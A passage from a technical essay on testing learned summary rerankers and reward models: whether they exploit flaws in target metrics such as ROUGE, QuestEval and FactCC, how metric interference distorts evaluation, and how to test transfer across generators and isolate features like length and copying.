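For every point of ROUGE-L gained, FactCC fell by 0.6 points with the reranker and by 5.2 with BRIO. Exploitation would produce this pattern, because a generator can raise its ROUGE score by writing phrases that references often contain, even where the article does not support them. Fine-tuning the generator, as BRIO does, also allows much larger changes than reranking, because a reranker can only pick among candidates to which BART already assigns high probability.

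But FactCC's own mistakes may account for much of the fall. It was trained to accept copied and machine-paraphrased sentences, so it may reject an accurate sentence that combines facts from several parts of the article or rewords them heavily. Suppose FactCC passes 90% of accurate sentences that copy the article and 50% of accurate sentences that reword it. An error-free generator that rewords a fifth of its sentences would score 82%, and one that rewords four fifths would score 58%. That difference of 24 points is slightly larger than BRIO's fall, even though neither generator makes any errors.

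The other metrics do not show whether the summaries became less accurate or only changed in style. CTC consistency fell, which fits both explanations, because a model that checks whether tokens are supported may also give lower scores to reworded ones. QuestEval, which compares answers to questions and so depends less on wording, rose slightly. That fits a change of style, but QuestEval also includes recall, so better coverage could have hidden a loss of accuracy. A tester could compare BRIO and BART on summaries that copy similar amounts of the source, or have readers check a sample of the sentences that FactCC rejects.

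Two results from machine translation show that either kind of metric can be wrong in such a conflict. In *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) generated up to 1,024 translations of each sentence with models of different sizes and selected one with a reference-free neural metric. For their high-resource languages, the smaller models always scored below the larger ones on metrics that count shared words or characters, however many candidates the smaller ones had. Human raters of English-to-Japanese translation, however, gave a 7-billion-parameter model with 1,024 candidates an average of 67.4 out of 100, and a 14-billion-parameter model with only one candidate 60.2. The sample was only 50 segments, but the advantage of smaller models with many candidates appeared repeatedly.

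In translation from English to Icelandic, the overlap metrics reflected a serious failure that did not show up in the neural metrics. The models often mixed in words from unrelated languages such as Chinese. As the number of candidates grew, overlap scores fell for all but the largest model, while every neural metric kept rising. A tester who ignored the falling overlap scores because of the Japanese results would have missed the problem.

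### A learned reranker against perfect selection

A reference-free target metric allows a further comparison. The tester can let the metric itself choose the summaries and then score its choices, and the reranker's, with the other metrics. If the reranker had learned the metric exactly, flaws included, the two sets of choices would be the same. Pernes and colleagues report both for QuestEval. The table shows the score of the learned reranker minus the score of perfect selection:

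| Dataset | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | QuestEval | CTC consistency | CTC relevance | FactCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | +0.16 | +0.14 | +0.18 | −1.47 | +0.25 | +0.42 | +0.97 |
| XSum | +0.13 | +0.09 | +0.09 | −2.39 | +0.03 | −0.07 | −0.24 |

On CNN/DailyMail, the learned reranker raises QuestEval less than perfect selection does, but it does better on all six other metrics. For example, it raises FactCC by 3.55, compared with 2.58 for perfect selection.

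A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose a candidate's QuestEval score is the sum of a part $a$ that other metrics also respond to and a part $b$ that is specific to QuestEval, such as the effect of which questions it happens to generate. The two parts are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1 among the candidates for a document. The best of eight draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean. Perfect selection maximises $a + b$, which has a standard deviation of 1.41, so it gains about 2.0, half from each part. A reranker that cannot predict $b$, but whose scores have a correlation of 0.8 with $a$, gains $0.8 \times 1.42 = 1.14$ in $a$ and nothing in $b$. Its total gain is only 57% of the perfect selector's, but it raises the other metrics more, because it gains 1.14 in $a$ rather than about 1.0.

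On this explanation, the reranker did better on the other metrics because it could not learn QuestEval's irregular errors. But $a$ could be a surface feature that all the metrics reward, such as copying, rather than quality. Another possible explanation is that the short input led the reranker to favour summaries of the articles' opening paragraphs. News articles usually put the main facts there, so that preference could raise the other metrics even if the reranker judged accuracy no better.

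The differences may also be partly chance. Most are below half a point, and the only one marked as significant is the difference on QuestEval itself. Pernes and colleagues also varied the diversity of the candidates on a separate validation set for CNN/DailyMail. At all four levels of diversity, the learned reranker scored lower than perfect selection on QuestEval and higher on ROUGE-L, CTC consistency and CTC relevance. At the highest level, its CTC consistency was 92.70, against 91.81 for perfect selection. The four levels used the same articles and the same reranker, so they are weaker evidence than four separate experiments, but their agreement makes pure chance less likely.

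On XSum, the learned reranker had hardly any advantage. It was slightly ahead on ROUGE and consistency, and behind on relevance and FactCC. If training had filtered out QuestEval's errors in general, the advantage should have appeared on XSum too. Either the errors on XSum are regular enough for the reranker to learn, or the other metrics are too unreliable on such abstractive summaries to show an improvement. A paired test on each of the six other columns, using only the per-document scores of the two sets of summaries, would show whether the differences are larger than chance would produce.

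### When agreement between metrics proves little

Scores on an evaluation metric can rise because it has the same flaws as the target metric. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in machine translation as metric interference, the use of the same or a related metric both to influence a system's outputs and to evaluate them. The paper distinguishes direct interference, in which a metric chooses among finished outputs, from indirect interference, in which it affects the generator's training. Pombal and colleagues expected direct interference to harm evaluation more, and their experiments supported this. A reranker trained to copy a metric also chooses among finished outputs, so the more accurate the copy, the more its effects should resemble direct interference.

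In the main experiment, a translation model with 7 billion parameters wrote 20 candidates for each sentence, and one metric at a time chose among them by minimum Bayes risk decoding. The baseline was the model's greedy output. These are some of the results for translation from English to Chinese, where COMET and BLEURT are neural metrics trained on human ratings, CometKiwi is a relative of COMET that needs no reference, and chrF counts shared sequences of characters:

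| Selection | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy output | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 43.23 |
| By COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 39.75 |
| By BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 38.91 |

Selecting by COMET raised COMET and CometKiwi but clearly lowered chrF, so whether a tester saw an improvement would have depended on the metric used. BLEURT fell slightly here, but in the other three translation directions the neural metrics all rose or fell together. Selecting with prompted or fine-tuned language models as judges had similar effects. In translation from Chinese to English, selecting with the judge Prometheus 2 raised its own score from 3.54 to 4.06 and lowered COMET from 81.58 to 80.78.

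Averages don't show how the distortion arises, so Pombal and colleagues also looked at single sentences. They first compared the greedy outputs of a larger model and the smaller model, which no metric had influenced. COMET and chrF agreed on the direction of change for more than 70% of sentences. After selection by COMET, they agreed for about 63%, and roughly a third of the sentences had a higher COMET score but a lower chrF score. Even for sentences whose chrF had not changed, COMET was higher on average. Because BLEURT and COMET scores for single sentences are strongly correlated (0.75), selection by BLEURT distorted COMET in a similar but weaker way.

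The chrF results alone could not show that COMET was wrong, because chrF gives low scores to good translations that use unexpected words. Human ratings from the WMT24 translation competition settled the question, since the relation between COMET and the human scores was distorted in the same way. A system that had selected its outputs with COMET also ranked first for every language pair on the automatic metrics, but not in the human ratings.

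Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, isolated one source of shared error, the pretraining of the evaluating model. They pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which determines the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each of the five on human preferences between summaries, again with five different seeds. This gave 25 reward models of each size, all trained on the same preferences and almost equally accurate on new ones. One reward model chose the best of several summaries of a Reddit post, and the others scored its choice. For the largest models, with 3 billion parameters, the average scores were:

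| Number of candidates | Scored by the model that chose | By models with the same pretraining | By models with different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 2.16 | 2.00 | 1.81 |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

With eight candidates, the gain was 1.48 when measured by the choosing model's own scores. It was 89% as large when measured by models with the same pretraining, and 76% as large when measured by models with different pretraining. These percentages were nearly the same with 64 candidates. The choosing model was no better or worse than the others, so the 24% shortfall is mostly due to it choosing summaries that it had mistakenly scored too high. More than half of that error would have gone undetected if the summaries had been scored only by models with the same pretraining.

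Even 76% is probably too generous, since all 25 models learned from the same preferences and could have picked up the same biases. Eisenstein and colleagues found that every model rewarded certain features too much, including length and copying, which is also why combining several models into an ensemble helped only partly. Yet the models often chose different summaries. With eight candidates, two of the largest models chose the same summary 66% of the time if they shared their pretraining and 50% of the time if they did not. Two evaluators' errors can therefore overlap even when they choose different summaries half the time.

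Soetedjo and colleagues used two related summarisation metrics, FENICE and FIZZ, which both split a summary into single facts and check each one against the document, without a reference summary. Choosing among sampled summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles by FENICE alone raised the average FIZZ score from 39.36 to 55.83, which is 37% of the gain from always choosing the summary with the highest FIZZ score. The results table leaves out this reranker's FENICE score, which avoids judging it by the metric it selected with, but FIZZ is too similar to FENICE to be independent evidence. The score on UniEval, which also rates fluency and coherence, rose by 28% of the gain from choosing by UniEval itself, so the improvement was not confined to the two related metrics.

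### Correcting an inflated score

Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MintAdjust, which estimates what the target metric's score would have been if the metric had not influenced the selection. It works in three steps:

1. Take outputs from one or more systems that did not use the target metric, and score them with the target metric and with several others.
2. Train a regression model to predict the target metric's score for each output from the scores of the other metrics.
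3. Apply the model to the outputs of the affected system, and use the predictions in place of the target metric's actual scores.

The correction needs no human ratings. As a simplified example, take a summary reranker with QuestEval as its target and ROUGE-L as the only other metric. Suppose that among BART's ordinary summaries, the average QuestEval score for a given ROUGE-L score is $30 + 0.3 \times \text{ROUGE-L}$. If the reranker chooses a summary with a ROUGE-L score of 42 and a QuestEval score of 47, the correction replaces the 47 with 42.6, the average QuestEval score of ordinary summaries with that ROUGE-L score. It treats the 4.4-point difference as inflation.

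The method's main weakness is that the correction in this example would also have removed a real improvement if QuestEval had detected one that ROUGE-L cannot. The correction also fails to remove gains that come from a flaw shared by all the metrics, because the flaw raises the predicted score along with the actual one. Using a larger and more varied set of metrics reduces both problems but does not eliminate them.

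In the tests on WMT24, MintAdjust improved only slightly on uncorrected COMET. Pombal and colleagues measured how well each method reproduced the human ranking of pairs of systems, with 1 as a perfect score. Every pair included the system that had used COMET to select its outputs. MintAdjust scored 0.8278 and uncorrected COMET 0.8277, or 0.685 and 0.678 when the opponents were only the strongest systems. Other choices of metrics and training systems reached up to 0.866, but that is the best of many variants on the same test data, so it probably overstates what a new user would get. Nobody seems to have tested the method on summaries yet. A developer could still use it as a warning sign, because a large gap between the actual and predicted scores means that the reranker's gain depends on something that only its target metric detects.

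The same tests show that switching to another metric does not necessarily help. XCOMET and MetricX, two strong neural metrics that were not used to choose the outputs, scored 0.820 and 0.822, slightly worse than COMET itself. chrF, the metric least related to COMET, scored only 0.596.

### Candidates that are close in quality

Metrics also disagree for a reason that has nothing to do with exploitation. Small differences between similar candidates are hard to measure. Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*, produced on average about 419 different summaries for each article in the CNN/DailyMail test set by selecting sentences from it. They divided each article's summaries into three equal bands of score and measured how similarly two metrics ordered them, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones:

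| Metrics compared | All summaries | Lowest third of the range | Middle third | Highest third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore and ROUGE-1 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.82 |

Without ties, a tau of 0.72 means that the metrics put 86% of pairs in the same order, and a tau of 0.40 means 70%. Agreement within a band is probably lower, since the averages include only articles for which the correlation was statistically significant. Bhandari and colleagues showed that agreement depends more on the width of the range of scores than on its position. An earlier study had concluded that metrics disagree mainly about good summaries, but they also disagreed about bad and mediocre ones when the scores were close together. Agreement also fell as references became more abstractive, so Bhandari and colleagues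 advise caution with automatic comparisons on datasets like XSum.

A reranker's gains on other metrics will therefore be small even if it exploits nothing. If two metrics have a linear correlation of 0.4 among a document's candidates, a candidate chosen for scoring 1.4 standard deviations above average on one should score only about 0.56 standard deviations above average on the other. A tester can measure this correlation on the full set of candidates, before selecting any, and use it to calculate the expected gain. If a reranker's gain on the second metric is clearly smaller than expected from its gain on the target, it has probably learned something peculiar to the target. A plain significance test cannot reveal this because it only compares the second gain with zero.

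### Choosing the evaluation metrics

The evaluation metrics should be meant to measure the same thing as the target metric but have different flaws. This rules out close variants of the target. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L, for example, rank even similar summaries in almost the same order, so a gain on one adds little evidence beyond a gain on the other.

A less obvious problem arises when the training and evaluation metrics use the same reference. On the validation set of Pernes and colleagues, perfect selection by CTC relevance reached a ROUGE-L of 44.32, while the reranker trained on relevance reached 42.67. On QuestEval, which uses no reference, the reranker scored slightly higher, at 43.70 against 43.52. Chance matches with the reference helped the perfect selector on both CTC relevance and ROUGE-L. A reranker can't benefit from such matches on new documents, but learning the habits of reference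 writers can still raise its scores on both metrics. A ROUGE-trained reranker therefore needs at least one evaluation metric that uses no reference, or a second reference from a different writer.

The evaluating model should also differ from the target, and from the reranker, in its pretraining and in the data used to fine-tune it. For common targets, this leads to the following choices:

| Target metric | Weak check | Better check | Weakness that remains |
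|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | ROUGE-1 or ROUGE-2 | QuestEval for coverage | QuestEval's recall gives credit for questions that the summary answers wrongly |
| CTC relevance | CTC consistency, or ROUGE with the same reference | QuestEval | All three may reward copied text |
| QuestEval | Another metric based on questions and answers | CTC consistency for accuracy, ROUGE for coverage | CTC gives a single false word little weight, and ROUGE ignores the document |
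| FENICE | FIZZ | A language model prompted to judge accuracy | The judge may rate text from its own model family too highly |
| A language model used as a judge | Another general language model | A metric fine-tuned on human labels | The labels may contain the raters' own biases |

An evaluation metric with a different design from the target doesn't help if it is inaccurate, as chrF's result in the translation tests shows. The best way to check both its accuracy and whether its errors differ from the target's is to use a few hundred pairs of summaries in which people have already marked the better one. Suppose the target and evaluation metrics each choose the wrong summary in 20% of the pairs. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 4% of the pairs, and the evaluation metric would be right in four fifths of the cases where the target is wrong. If both are wrong in 15%, the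 evaluation metric is right in only a quarter of those cases, and a loophole in the target will usually go undetected. The pairs should come from the same generator as the reranker's candidates and be as close in quality, since easy pairs make metrics look more accurate and more alike.

The tester should choose the metrics before seeing the reranker's scores, because almost any reranker will have a few cells out of 28 that look convincing.

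## Reranking summaries from other generators

A reranker can raise several metrics on one generator's summaries and still fail on another's. The cross-generator test checks for this by applying the reranker, without retraining, to candidate summaries from a new generator. The reranker should still raise its metric's score if it has learned to approximate that metric. If it relies on patterns specific to the generator it was trained on, it should raise the score less or even lower it.

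Suppose generator A invents a detail in 10% of its short summaries and 40% of its long ones, while generator B does so in 40% of its short summaries and 10% of its long ones. Each produces one short and one long candidate per document. Choosing between the two at random gives a summary with an invented detail 25% of the time for either generator. A reranker that has learned from A's summaries to prefer short ones lowers that rate to 10% for A but raises it to 40% for B.

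The test cannot detect flaws in the metric itself, because they affect summaries from every generator. CTC consistency gives a single false word little weight no matter which model wrote it. A reranker can therefore pass on BART, PEGASUS and a current large language model even if it prefers long copied passages with one wrong word over accurate paraphrases. Passing is evidence only against shortcuts that do not work on the new generator.

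Failure on another generator's summaries is ambiguous too, because the reranker may still have learned something about quality. For example, it may have learned to spot wrong names and dates but fail on a generator whose errors are mostly unsupported conclusions, because its training candidates contained too few errors of that kind.

### From BART to PEGASUS

Pernes and colleagues trained all their rerankers on BART candidates, then had them choose among eight PEGASUS summaries of each document. The table shows how much each reranker raised its target metric over the generator's first choice. The last column divides the gain on PEGASUS by the gain on BART.

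| Dataset | Target metric | Gain on BART | PEGASUS, before and after | Gain on PEGASUS | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | ROUGE-L | 1.23 | 36.74 → 37.66 | 0.92 | 75% |
| CNN/DailyMail | QuestEval | 0.99 | 41.22 → 42.28 | 1.06 | 107% |
| CNN/DailyMail | CTC relevance | 1.65 | 59.09 → 61.05 | 1.96 | 119% |
| XSum | ROUGE-L | 1.30 | 38.53 → 39.16 | 0.63 | 48% |
| XSum | QuestEval | 1.62 | 28.55 → 29.82 | 1.27 | 78% |
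| XSum | CTC relevance | 2.57 | 53.32 → 55.33 | 2.01 | 78% |

All six gains on PEGASUS were statistically significant, so the rerankers cannot have relied mainly on features specific to BART's summaries. But the QuestEval reranker captured only 40% of the available gain on BART itself, so the paper goes too far in concluding that the rerankers "have learned to mimic the respective metrics faithfully".

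The 75% for ROUGE-L on CNN/DailyMail is probably too low. PEGASUS scored almost 4 points below BART on ROUGE-L but only 0.45 below it on ROUGE-1, which suggests that the software split the two generators' summaries into sentences differently. On ROUGE-1, the same reranker raised BART's score by 1.26 points and PEGASUS's by 1.16, or 92% as much.

On CNN/DailyMail the other metrics rose as well, under every reranker. Even FactCC, which had fallen by 0.73 when the ROUGE-L reranker chose among BART summaries, rose by 1.32 on PEGASUS. The XSum results were mixed:

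| Target metric | ROUGE-L | QuestEval | CTC consistency | CTC relevance | FactCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (PEGASUS's scores) | 38.53 | 28.55 | 82.02 | 53.32 | 24.10 |
| ROUGE-L | +0.63 | −0.03 | −0.01 | −1.45 | +1.94 |
| QuestEval | −0.13 | +1.27 | +0.70 | +0.06 | −1.16 |
| CTC relevance | −0.03 | +0.23 | +1.16 | +2.01 | −1.53 |

On BART's XSum candidates, none of these three rerankers lowered any metric. The ROUGE-L reranker raised relevance by 0.69 on BART's candidates but lowered it from 53.32 to 51.87 on PEGASUS's. The relevance reranker left FactCC unchanged on BART's candidates but lowered it from 24.10 to 22.57 on PEGASUS's. The rerankers' gains on their own metrics therefore carried over to PEGASUS better than their gains on other metrics.

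This weakens the argument that the rerankers learned a general sense of quality, but does not refute it. FactCC is unreliable on summaries as abstractive as XSum's, and it moved in the opposite direction to relevance under all three rerankers. The paper also marks significance only for the best score in each column, so it doesn't show whether any of the falls is significant. The metrics may also conflict more on PEGASUS's summaries, which could be checked by using QuestEval directly to choose among them. A fall in FactCC would then point to a conflict between the metrics, while a rise would point to a problem with the reranker.

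PEGASUS is also a fairly easy test, because both generators learned to summarise from the same datasets, and so from the same reference writers. If both picked up a habit from those writers, such as the invitations to click for more news, a reranker that had learned to favour it would do equally well on either generator's summaries, so the experiment cannot reveal shortcuts of this kind.

A similar experiment a year earlier gives some support to the XSum result. Liu, Dou and Liu (2021), in *RefSum*, trained a BERT-based ranker called Refactor to order candidates by ROUGE, using 16 BART summaries for each XSum article. When it chose among four PEGASUS candidates, ROUGE-1 rose from 47.12 to 47.45. After further training on PEGASUS's own candidates, ROUGE-1 was 47.32. The gains are small, but training on BART's summaries did no visible harm, perhaps because the 16 BART candidates were more varied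 than the four from PEGASUS.

Their CNN/DailyMail reranker gained less when its training candidates were less like the test candidates. They first trained it only on combinations of article sentences, without any generator's output. This version improved BART's ROUGE-1 by 0.52 points, compared with 0.89 after fine-tuning on BART's candidates. On GSum, a stronger system built on BART, it scored 0.05 below the system's first choice, while the fine-tuned version scored 0.25 above it.

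### Choosing between generators

In the experiments so far, all of a document's candidates came from one generator. A reranker can also choose among summaries from several generators. This is a different task, because the reranker can do well just by recognising which system wrote each summary and preferring the stronger systems.

Suppose a document has eight candidate summaries, four from a strong generator and four from a weak one. Of the 28 possible pairs, 16 contain one summary from each generator and 12 contain two from the same generator. If the strong generator's summary is better in 80% of the mixed pairs, a reranker that always prefers the strong generator and guesses on the other pairs will correctly order, on average, 12.8 of the mixed pairs and 6 of the others. Its overall accuracy is 67%, although it cannot tell a good summary from a bad one by the same generator.

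Liu and colleagues tested selection across systems with 19 existing CNN/DailyMail summarisers. They used the version of Refactor trained on article sentences, with no fine-tuning on any system's output. To keep one strong system from dominating, they grouped the summarisers by average ROUGE-1 and had Refactor choose only within a group:

| Range of average ROUGE-1 | Systems | Random choice | Best single system | Refactor | Perfect selection |
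|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39–40 | 3 | 39.88 | 39.98 | 40.45 | 45.28 |
| 41–42 | 8 | 41.44 | 41.89 | 43.20 | 50.14 |
| 42–43 | 3 | 42.10 | 42.27 | 43.38 | 47.37 |
| 43–44 | 2 | 43.58 | 43.97 | 44.07 | 47.60 |
| 44–45 | 3 | 44.58 | 44.68 | 45.29 | 50.29 |

Refactor beat the best single system in every group, by 0.10 to 1.31 points. The systems in each group were almost equally strong on average, and always choosing the strongest would only have matched that baseline. Refactor must therefore have picked up some differences in quality between individual summaries, at least as ROUGE measures quality. However, it captured only 3% to 22% of the available gain, and some of that gain depends on chance matches with the reference.

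As Liu and colleagues widened the groups to include systems of more unequal strength, Refactor beat the best system less often. A random baseline can be misleading here. In a separate test, Refactor chose among summaries from BART (ROUGE-1 of 44.26), GSum (45.93) and Refactor itself used as a summariser (44.13). Its choices scored 45.27, better than random choice (44.82) but worse than always using GSum. Fine-tuning on the three systems' outputs raised the score to 46.12, above GSum. Part of the problem may be that Refactor's own summaries were the extracts it had already scored highest, so any errors in those scores would have favoured them again.

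A developer who wants to combine several generators needs the best single generator as the baseline. Testing selection among summaries from the same generator reveals more about what the reranker has learned. The two results belong in separate columns.

### Large language models as the new generator

Jiang, Lin and Ren (2022), in *PairReranker*, made a larger jump. Their reranker reads a document with two candidates at once and judges which is better. They trained it on PEGASUS candidates for CNN/DailyMail and then applied it unchanged to summaries from GPT-3, a general language model that they prompted for summaries. They did the same with SummaReranker. The ROUGE-1 scores were:

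| Reranker | PEGASUS, before and after | Gain | GPT-3, before and after | Gain | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PairReranker | 44.56 → 47.29 | 2.73 | 37.96 → 40.41 | 2.45 | 90% |
| SummaReranker | 44.56 → 47.16 | 2.60 | 37.96 → 39.62 | 1.66 | 64% |

Perfect selection would have scored 45.46 on GPT-3, so PairReranker achieved a third of the possible gain on a generator unlike any in its training. But the percentages in the last column overstate both rerankers' performance, because the GPT-3 baseline is the average of 15 sampled candidates, which is easier to beat than the PEGASUS baseline, the first choice of beam search. The GPT-3 test also used only 1,000 documents, mostly shorter ones.

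On another task, writing a sentence from a few given concepts, SummaReranker lowered the score of T5, the generator it was trained on, from 15.48 to 15.29 on CIDEr, a metric based on word overlap. It raised GPT-3's score from 11.12 to 13.21. This gain probably arose because the average GPT-3 candidate left more room for improvement. SummaReranker is unlikely to have been better at ranking GPT-3's candidates, since it could not improve on T5's first choice.

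The summarisation result also doesn't show what PairReranker had learned. CNN/DailyMail references have a recognisable style of a few short, separate statements, and GPT-3 had no training on that dataset's reranking task that would have made its summaries uniform in length or style. Choosing the candidates closest to the references in length and form would raise ROUGE without making the summaries more accurate. Jiang and colleagues report only ROUGE for these summaries and do not control for length.

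Tests from 2025 and 2026 use newer models, but mostly on mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a full cross-generator test. The researchers fine-tuned language models to pick the correct one of two answers to a question. They trained these judges on answers from older, weaker models such as Gemma 2 and Qwen 2, then tested them on answers from newer, stronger models such as Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3. Each pair held one right and one wrong answer from the same generator, so a judge could not succeed by recognising a model's style. A judge also had to pick the right answer in both orders.

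Every judge did worse on the stronger models' answers. The judges may have relied on shortcuts, but a strong model's mistakes may also be harder to spot. Singh and colleagues therefore trained other judges on the stronger models' answers and compared both groups on the same test. The new training data improved accuracy by up to 7.6 percentage points on olympiad-style mathematics for judges trained with DPO, a method that uses pairs of good and bad judgements. Judges trained only to imitate good judgements improved little, so much of their drop probably came from harder answers. The judges trained on stronger models' answers also did about as well on the weaker models' answers as the judges trained on them, so retraining on current output is fairly safe.

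*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that models that score the steps of a solution are often inaccurate when they have not trained on the generator's own output. The result in *AgentRM* (2025) is more encouraging. A reward model trained on the behaviour of Llama 3 8B raised the success of Llama 3 70B by 12.6 points on tasks that require a series of actions. The two generators belong to the same family, which probably helped.

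*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) compares several step-scoring models on three generators, with 64 solutions to each mathematics problem. The baseline was a majority vote, which takes the most common answer. Three of the five existing models beat the vote on the weakest generator, one of them by 33.2% to 22.8%. None beat it on the strongest, where the same model scored 69.6% and the vote 70.6%. The paper's new model did best on all three generators. The vote improves as a generator gets more answers right, so the existing models' lost advantage is only partial evidence that they transfer poorly.

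### Running the test

A developer with a summary reranker and access to several current models could proceed as follows:

1. Hold out whole generators, not just some of their summaries. With five generators, train on four and test on the fifth, then repeat until each has been the fifth. Use new documents throughout, so that a drop cannot come from the documents.
2. Choose generators that differ in model family and in the data they learned to summarise from. Another checkpoint of the same model, or another model fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail, shares too many habits. The reranker's own base model matters too: *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models were much less useful for training a generator when the two had different base models. That result concerns training, not reranking, but it is a reason to vary the pairing.
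3. Match length. Ask every generator for summaries of about the same length, then repeat the test on candidates for the same document that differ by no more than a few words. If the gain disappears, the reranker was mostly choosing by length. *RM-Bench* (2024) applies the same idea to reward models, with pairs of answers from one model and versions of each that control for style.
4. Measure the gain within each generator, using the same kind of baseline and the same number of candidates for all of them.
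5. Compare the result with perfect selection and with a reranker trained on the new generator.

The last step is needed because the gain kept also depends on how varied the new candidates are. The QuestEval reranker of Pernes and colleagues gained 0.99 points on BART's CNN/DailyMail summaries, where perfect selection gained 2.46, and 1.06 on those from PEGASUS. They do not report perfect selection for PEGASUS. Suppose it would have gained 3.5 points:

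$$\frac{\text{share on PEGASUS}}{\text{share on BART}} = \frac{1.06/3.5}{0.99/2.46} = \frac{0.30}{0.40} = 0.75$$

The reranker would then have kept 107% of its gain but only 75% of its ability to find the good candidates. If a reranker trained on PEGASUS gained 1.4 points on the same summaries, the missing 25% would be due to the training candidates. If it also gained only 1.06 points, the reranker trained on BART would have lost none of its ranking ability, because PEGASUS's summaries would just be harder to rank.

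Testing more documents makes the result for one generator more precise but does little to predict the result for the next one. Suppose five held-out generators give gains kept of 107%, 90%, 85%, 60% and 40%. The average is 76%, but a 95% confidence interval for the average over similar generators runs from about 44% to 109%. The move from BART to PEGASUS is only one observation of this kind, however many articles it used. The lowest result is worth examining because it may reveal a trait that the other generators share with the training data.

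### Changing the domain as well

A harder test also changes the kind of document, for example from news to medical articles or meeting transcripts. The tester should first change the generator and the domain separately, because changing only both together would not show whether a drop came from the new generator, the new domain or their combination. If a reranker keeps 90% of its share with a new generator on news, 80% with the old generator on transcripts and 30% with both changes, it probably depends on features that still work after either change but not after both.

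Evidence on new domains is mixed. Singh and colleagues found that nearly all their judges did worse on new questions than on new answers to questions seen in training, even when the same generators wrote the answers. In *AgentRM*, by contrast, training a reward model on one task mostly improved its choices on others. Ravaut and colleagues report an average gain of 7.5% in ROUGE, across 30 combinations, when they reranked the output of summarisers trained on one dataset and applied to another. But their reranker combines eight fixed features, such as overlap with the source and length, and is not trained on human-written summaries. Their result therefore shows that reranking can help a generator outside its domain, but not that a trained reranker would still work there.

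The metric may fail in the new domain as well. Pernes and colleagues warn that their metrics rely on models trained on news, which makes them less reliable elsewhere. A reranker could then reproduce its metric perfectly on medical articles and still pick poor summaries. The developer should first check the metric against readers' judgements of summaries from the new domain.

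## Testing which features of a summary the reranker rewards

The tests so far can suggest that a reranker exploits a flaw, but not which one. To find out, a tester can check whether the chosen summaries differ from the rejected ones in features such as length, then change one feature at a time and record how the reranker's score changes. Running the same checks on the target metric shows whether the flaw came from the metric or arose in the reranker.

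### Comparing chosen and rejected candidates

This comparison needs only the candidates and the reranker's choices. For each document, the tester takes the value of a feature in the chosen candidate, subtracts its average among the rejected ones, and averages the differences over all documents. Four features are a sensible start:

| Feature | Measure | Why a good summary might have more of it | How it could be a loophole |
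|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Number of words | It covers more of the document | Extra supported words make an error count for less in an average |
| Copying | Share of words that occur in the document; average length of copied passages | Copied text is rarely false | The metric may reward copying for its own sake |
| Names and numbers | How many there are, and how many also occur in the document | It is more specific | The metric may accept any name from the document, even in the wrong role |
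| Repetition | Share of three-word sequences that occur more than once | No good reason | A supported sentence counts twice |

A reranker's preference for a feature is not a flaw if readers share it. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI trained reward models on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts and compared the models' preferences with people's. When both summaries came from the same 6.7-billion-parameter generator, people preferred the longer one in 56.9% of pairs, and a reward model of the same size did so in 60.3%. People preferred the summary that copied more in 56.4% of pairs, and the reward model did so in 58.0%. The reward model therefore favoured length slightly more than people did, while its preference for copying was close to theirs.

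Features also overlap, since longer candidates usually contain more names. A regression estimates the contribution of each feature with the others held constant. Let $s_{dc}$ be the reranker's score for candidate $c$ of document $d$, with the sign reversed if the score is an energy:

$$s_{dc} = \alpha_d + \beta_1\,\text{length}_{dc} + \beta_2\,\text{copying}_{dc} + \beta_3\,\text{names}_{dc} + \beta_4\,\text{repetition}_{dc} + \varepsilon_{dc}$$

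Each document has its own constant $\alpha_d$, because training does not make scores comparable between documents. The last term is the part of the score that the features do not explain. If the tester expresses scores and features in standard deviations, a $\beta_1$ of 0.4 means a candidate one standard deviation longer than another scores 0.4 standard deviations higher when the other features are equal.

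Regression can also adjust an evaluation for length, as Stiennon and colleagues did with their human ratings. On CNN/DailyMail, raters gave the first three sentences of an article an average of 6.23 out of 7 and the human-written reference summary 5.54. But the opening sentences were longer, averaging 475 characters compared with 314 for the references. The regression predicted that they would score 5.68 if they were as short as the references, so length accounted for about four fifths of their advantage.

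Adjusting for length can remove too much, because a longer summary may score higher by covering more, and readers may want that coverage. If the system has a strict length limit, the adjusted figure is the relevant one. Otherwise the tester should report both the adjusted and unadjusted figures.

### Matching candidates for length and copying

The regression above assumes that each feature has a linear effect. Matching avoids this assumption by comparing only candidates for the same document that are about the same length and copy about the same amount from it.

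Suppose a tester has 1,000 documents with two candidates each, and readers have found one accurate and the other not. All the candidates are about the same length. The reranker picks the accurate candidate in 68% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The tester then divides the pairs by copying:

| Which candidate copies longer passages | Pairs | Reranker picks the accurate one |
|---|---|---|
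| The accurate one | 600 | 540 (90%) |
| The inaccurate one | 150 | 15 (10%) |
| Neither | 250 | 125 (50%) |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 680 (68%) |

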